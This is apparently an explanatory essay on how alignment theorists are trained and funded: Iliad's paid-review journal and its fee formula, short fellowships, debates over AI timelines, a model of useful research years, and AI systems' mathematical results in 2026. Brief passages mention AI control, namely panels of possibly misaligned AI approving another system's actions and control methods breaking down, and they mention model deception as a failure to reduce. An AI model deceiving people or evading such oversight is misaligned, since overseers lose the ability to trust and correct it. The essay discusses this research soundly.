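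For the 2025 conference, Iliad offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing a public summary of the reviewers' discussion. The cost averaged about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but later replies to authors were slow. The conference also set deadlines, so it's unclear whether the payments made reviewers work faster.

The experiment led to a permanent journal, *Alignment*, which has its own editors and gets operational help from Iliad. Its eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game, and the philosopher Seth Lazar. A paper has to be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular AI model disappeared, such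 as theorems, impossibility results and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They also invite counterexamples and refutations, which gives people who disagree with a definition a reason to write up their criticism properly.

Each accepted paper will carry a "reviewer abstract" as well as the authors' own. In one to three paragraphs, a reviewer explains what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. The authors can ask for changes, and can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewer can't agree. Iliad tried these abstracts in 2025, and they caused little conflict. They suit alignment theory well because outsiders can infer from an ordinary journal's acceptance that a proof is probably right, but not whether experts find its assumptions plausible.

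Reviewers of a mathematical paper may need days to check it, and most journals pay them nothing. The Alignment Journal proposed a starting scale that can be written as

fee = q × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for the abstract

Here q is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. The basic fee for a 20-page paper is $100 + $400 = $500. A reviewer who submits a standard review one week early earns another $100, or $600 in total. A reviewer who submits an excellent review two weeks early earns 2 × $500 + $200 = $1,200, and writing the abstract raises the total to $1,500.

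The pay scale rewards speed quite heavily on short papers. The basic fee for ten pages is $300, so a reviewer earns as much for a standard review sent three weeks early as for an excellent one sent on time.

A bigger problem for theorists is that the page count excludes appendices, where authors often put their proofs. If a 20-page paper has a 60-page appendix that takes 40 hours to check, the reviewer earns nothing extra for that work unless the editor judges the review excellent. The bonus is then $500, or $12.50 an hour. The editors expected to adjust the scale and mentioned counting "effective" pages for papers with long appendices, which would help if the count reflected how hard the proofs are to check.

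The editors considered an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 spent on the research behind a typical American paper. That seems good value if it buys a careful reading. But some government employees, including AISI's, and some foreign students can't accept the money, though they can send it to a charity. The editors acknowledged that they might be tempted to overpay their friends, which is a real danger when so few people work on the subject.

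The journal first invited selected authors, then opened to everyone on 22 October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, in *The Alignment Journal*). It pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. On opening day, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published, and the journal does not appear to have published any by early December. Two of the four still had neither of the two reviewers they needed. One of these is about when a panel of AI systems, each of which may be misaligned, can safely approve another system's actions. Few people know both the game theory and the alignment literature well enough to judge such a paper, so the journal may have more trouble finding reviewers than paying them.

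### Whether short parts add up

Nobody is publicly known to have completed the residency, the Intensive and a fellowship, and also published in the journal. The residency was a pilot for the other two programmes, so there would be little point in doing all three. Someone who did would have had at most 24 weeks of training (6 + 4 + 14), less than a six-month PIBBSS affiliateship. The longest follow-on grant that Iliad hoped to help people win would bring the total to about two and a half years, but getting that far would have required four separate successful applications, three to Iliad and one to a funder.

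The best evidence that separate parts can work together is one of the four papers under review, Santiago Cifuentes's theorem about agents and their world models. Dovetail provided the problem, the pay and the supervision, and Iliad's journal is now looking for independent experts to check the result. One of the two reviewers was in place in October. A university does much the same for a doctoral student's first paper, but here two organisations did it without a shared plan for what Cifuentes should do next.

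It worked partly because the problem fitted into a few months. Logical induction took about four years from Demski's framework to the finished paper. A theorist on a series of 14-week fellowships would have trouble justifying such a long problem in any single application, and would probably choose a smaller one each time. A new mentor might also want them to change subjects, and they would lose part of every fellowship to finding the next position.

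| Condition | Intensive | Fellowship | Conferences | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure years | Absent: four weeks | Absent: 11 to 14 weeks | Absent | Absent |
| Close supervision | Absent: teachers but no supervisor | Partly restored: a mentor, with no stated hours | Absent | Absent |
| Taught foundations | Partly restored: 20 subjects, one day each | Partly restored: Intensive lectures when the dates overlap | Absent | Absent |
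| Problems of suitable size | Absent: exercises only | Partly restored: a project developed with a mentor | Absent | Absent |
| Expert checking | Absent: solutions to exercises only | Partly restored: the mentor | Partly restored: reviewed proceedings | Partly restored: paid reviewers, but no papers published yet |
| Peers | Partly restored: 16 students in April, for four weeks | Partly restored: other fellows and Intensive students nearby | Partly restored: five days at a time | Absent |
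| Credential with a next post | Absent | Absent: help with grant applications, but no post | Absent | Partly restored: a citable paper, but no post |

More jobs may soon open for people who finish these programmes. Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

Iliad's programmes are most useful to someone who already has a doctoral place. A mathematics student whose department has no alignment researchers could take the Intensive one summer and a fellowship the next, attend the Carnegie Mellon meeting each March and send a thesis chapter to the journal. The student would get training in alignment from Iliad while the university provided a salary, a supervisor and a degree. Someone without a university place who took one Intensive and one 14-week fellowship would need another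 income for the other 34 weeks of the year.

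## Whether years of training still pay when AI advances quickly

A theorist who begins four years of training in December 2026 will finish at the end of 2030. By then AI systems may do alignment theory better than people, or an unaligned system may have caused the disaster theorists hoped to prevent. In either case the training would come too late. MIRI closed its theory team partly because its leaders expected powerful AI sooner, and Iliad gave a similar reason for adding short fellowships.

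Advice to newcomers depends heavily on when they expect transformative AI. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a forum post, calls the degree unattractive for anyone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive within five years. The case is much better if it is ten years away, since a graduate would still have about five years to contribute. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* objects that a doctorate locks people in for three to seven years. That overstates the commitment a little, because students can leave, and 31% of those in Sowell's data did.

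### Whether theory can arrive in time

In the advertisement for the 2026 PIBBSS fellowship, Kosoy answered the objection by arguing that even successful governance would only provide more time, which somebody would still have to use. If governments delayed superintelligence by ten years and nobody had trained any theorists, training them would take up much of the delay. Kosoy also thinks extra theorists would speed up the learning-theoretic agenda because it has many problems that people could work on in parallel.

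Paul Christiano returned in 2026 to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In that case, he expects any delay to last months or years and people to spend most of it on emergencies, so they would need to have done much of the thinking beforehand. ARC is trying to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour so that it can predict what they will do in new situations. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

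He also thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, its researchers have a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. So his argument supports paying trained theorists now much more than training new ones, since a doctoral student who started in 2026 would still be taking courses at that point.

Other theorists doubt that the work can arrive in time. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would join a team at Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, which reunites three former MIRI theorists. But Gillen considers their work, and most other AI safety work, unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

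Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, is more pessimistic. In the forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Benson-Tilsen guessed that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem, and doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts that matter. If that is right, long training in today's agendas would be a poor use of time even if AI advanced slowly. The guess was a rough personal estimate, but a working mathematician in the same discussion agreed with another commenter that many of the field's problems seemed either ill-defined or too hard.

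Theorists could also leave unfinished work for AI systems to complete. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argued that people can better direct AI systems' research in areas that people already partly understand, so incomplete theory has value even if no human could finish it for decades.

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about who would direct the AI agents. Nikola Jurkovic thought AI companies would assign agents only to research their leaders respected, so theorists should work on their credibility. John Wentworth, an independent theorist, replied that outsiders could use publicly available models and mainly needed the skill to direct them. Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS pointed out that the companies have far more computing power. Charbel-Raphaël estimated that short timelines made such research about ten times less useful, and warned that a flawed theory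 could steer AI researchers in the wrong direction.

Nesov's argument is persuasive for someone who already has partial results, but less so for a student, who has little to hand over after a year of courses. But people normally gain credibility and skill at directing research through long training, so Jurkovic's and Wentworth's points favour some version of it.

### A simple model of useful years

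A small calculation illustrates the trade-off. It is not a forecast. Two people start today, and both will stop work in year 14. One trains for four years and the other for three months. Each year there is the same risk that human theory stops mattering, so the chance that it still matters after t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time until it stops. Someone who trains for L years can then expect this many useful years afterwards:

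m × (e^(−L/m) − e^(−14/m))

If m is 5, the risk is about 18% a year. A person with four years of training can then expect 1.9 useful years, while a person with three months of training can expect 4.5. The person with four years of training must therefore be 2.3 times as productive to achieve as much. If m is 20, they must be 1.5 times as productive.

The last column of the table assumes that the long-term student also does research in years three and four, at the same rate as the person who trained for three months.

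| Average years until human theory stops mattering | Useful years after three months of training | Useful years after four years of training | Productivity factor needed | Factor needed if students do research in years three and four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| It never stops | 13.8 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

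Even if AI never replaced theorists, the longer-trained person would need to be 1.4 times as productive to make up for starting later. If AI replaces theorists after an average of five years, doing research during training lowers the required factor from 2.3 to 1.7, which is a good reason to give students a real problem early.

One contributor to the forum discussion *Broad Timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. If the risk is constant over time, a 50% chance within five years implies an average wait of 7.2 years, which would require a factor of 1.9. This conversion is rough because human theory might remain useful for a while after AI research is fully automated.

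Nobody appears to have measured the real factor for alignment theorists. It could be far above 2.3, since someone who can't follow the mathematics may never prove anything. It could also be close to one for a strong mathematician who gets a well-prepared problem, like the one Dovetail had ready for Cifuentes. The averages also don't show the risk of finishing too late. If m is 5, there is a 55% chance that human theory stops mattering before the four-year student finishes.

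The model counts every useful year equally, which is debatable. The *Broad Timelines* contributor would give extra weight to early arrival dates, because those scenarios are more dangerous and easier to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether work aimed at early dates does more good.

The most doubtful assumption is that a theorist's usefulness ends all at once. Suppose that when AI takes over, the person with four years of training keeps a fifth of their value because they can judge what the AI produces, while the other person keeps none. At an average of five years, the factor needed falls from 2.3 to about 1.3, even if students produce nothing during training. Whether the training is worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on which parts of the work AI takes over first.

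### What AI systems proved in 2026

AI systems took over a large part of theorem proving in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a problem open since 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). The commentator Zvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that by August an internal OpenAI model had solved ten major open problems, using computing that would have cost a customer about $2,000. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its agents had found in 88 hours.

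On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 of the about 4,000 long-standing problems it had given its agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model, and that 127 came with proofs a computer could check. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a proof in Lean, a widely used proof-checking language (Zvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

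One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which sets limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. A doctoral student working on a famous open problem now runs a serious risk that a model will solve it before the student finishes the thesis.

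AI systems also solve small, clearly stated problems well, and Dunbar and Cifuentes both started from problems of this kind. Supervisors can still assign such problems as exercises, but a student can no longer count on being the first to solve one.

The number of solved problems is a poor measure of progress. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that the number of preprints in some areas of mathematics has doubled in less than a year, but that the value of AI's contributions is hard to quantify. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Peter Woit wrote in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians really want new understanding, for which solved problems are a proxy.

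### Definitions and the meaning of theorems

Before an AI system can solve a problem, somebody has to state it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, which became a favourite test for AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing them, had to work out the most sensible version of each unclear one, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Few questions in agent foundations are stated that precisely. Nobody can give a prover the question "How can a mind reason about a world too large for it?" until they have defined a mind, a world and what counts as reasoning well.

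Somebody also has to decide what a finished theorem means, which a proof checker such as Lean can't do. Suppose a system proves that every agent meeting four conditions will let people switch it off. If no agent can meet all four, the theorem is true but useless, and Lean will still accept it. Cifuentes's result about robots that can't see their surroundings needs the same scrutiny.

Theorists who have tried AI on this kind of work report limited help. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 discussion, David Lorell's collaborator wrote that they found models good at retrieving known facts and writing code, and occasionally able to complete a dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel, the models were "almost always useless". Lorell was still testing the newest models, which were better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

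Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, had better results. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026), they describe giving an AI system a rough outline and getting back rigorous proofs. It also turned their informal ideas into precise definitions, which were a great first draft but needed correcting. They think some of their later papers are substantially better than they would have been without AI. However, they already knew their subject well enough to notice a bad definition, which a beginner may not.

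Tests outside mathematics show similar weaknesses in judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including planning research projects, and the best two scored 65% on average. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. In November, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after biology tests, as Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

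AI does much better when it can use a score to see which ideas work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed and tested ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. In another experiment, Anthropic found that agents devised better methods for reducing failures such as deception than experienced researchers had proposed. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

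In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, says he thinks researchers can partly work around poor judgement by letting models try many things, including some that a person with better taste would skip, and then filtering the results. This is a good plan where a filter exists. But if models produced a thousand candidate definitions of an agent's goals, some person or system would still have to tell which one is right, and a mistake might not show up in any test.

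So far, AI's mathematical results have changed the work of trained theorists more than they have ended it. Skill at proving things is worth less than it was a year ago, and more of what a person can add comes from choosing definitions and interpreting theorems. AI may come to do this work too. One mathematician has already used Claude and GPT to write more than 100 pages of open problems for a new collection on AI safety, though it is too early to know whether the problems are good.

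### How students would learn to judge

People have usually learned to judge definitions by proving many theorems themselves. *Even more on AI and math* was written by a researcher who had solved an open problem in 2026 and doubted they could have done it without years of proving related results. The researcher also wondered whether they would have done all that work if they could have pressed a button and waited an hour for the answer. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu raises the same problem from a student's perspective, asking how much students should struggle with a question that a model could answer for them.

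AI could shorten some of the training. If students can ask for explanations and missing steps at any hour, onboarding may take less than the six weeks Dovetail needed. But the benefit so far may be modest. *LLMs in math 2026* (Pixton, August 2026) reports that models had become a small net help to its author's own mathematical understanding that year. It would make sense for supervisors to have students prove some results by hand, let AI do the routine parts of the rest, and spend the time saved on criticising definitions. None of the programmes for alignment theorists appears to have published results from training people this way.

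### What theory groups are doing about it

Resolution is the largest effort to combine theory with AI. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at AISI, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured mathematics post to work on alignment. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It argues that theory makes automation safer because proofs help researchers reject false progress. However, it is not confident that automation will work in time.

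Coefficient Giving decided on its $160 million grant to Resolution within six weeks of the first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part is larger than the total budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI. That programme kept its theorists when it cancelled its machine-learning phase.

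No alignment theory group appears to have reported that AI systems now do most of its work. ARC comes close. Its researchers use "extensive AI assistance", and it is hiring someone to automate more of the work. Resolution expects to start by having people and AI agents build results together, step by step. Gillen joined partly to try this, but is unsure how much it will help with agent foundations.

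Resolution's hiring plans are harder to reconcile with its view of research. It thinks choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn this through long experience and intensive mentorship. Yet it doesn't currently plan to hire anyone who needs much mentorship. It admits this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, and is looking for ways to create posts for those with their own research agendas. One per cent of Resolution's grant would pay four people for three and a half years at the rate PIBBSS estimated in 2024.

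Gillen's team plans to take on interns and junior researchers, but only after it has recruited more experienced people. If AI is advancing quickly, that delay lowers the chance that their training will be useful. On the model's five-year average, someone who starts four years of training today has a 45% chance of finishing while human theory still matters. Someone who waits two years for a place has a 30% chance.
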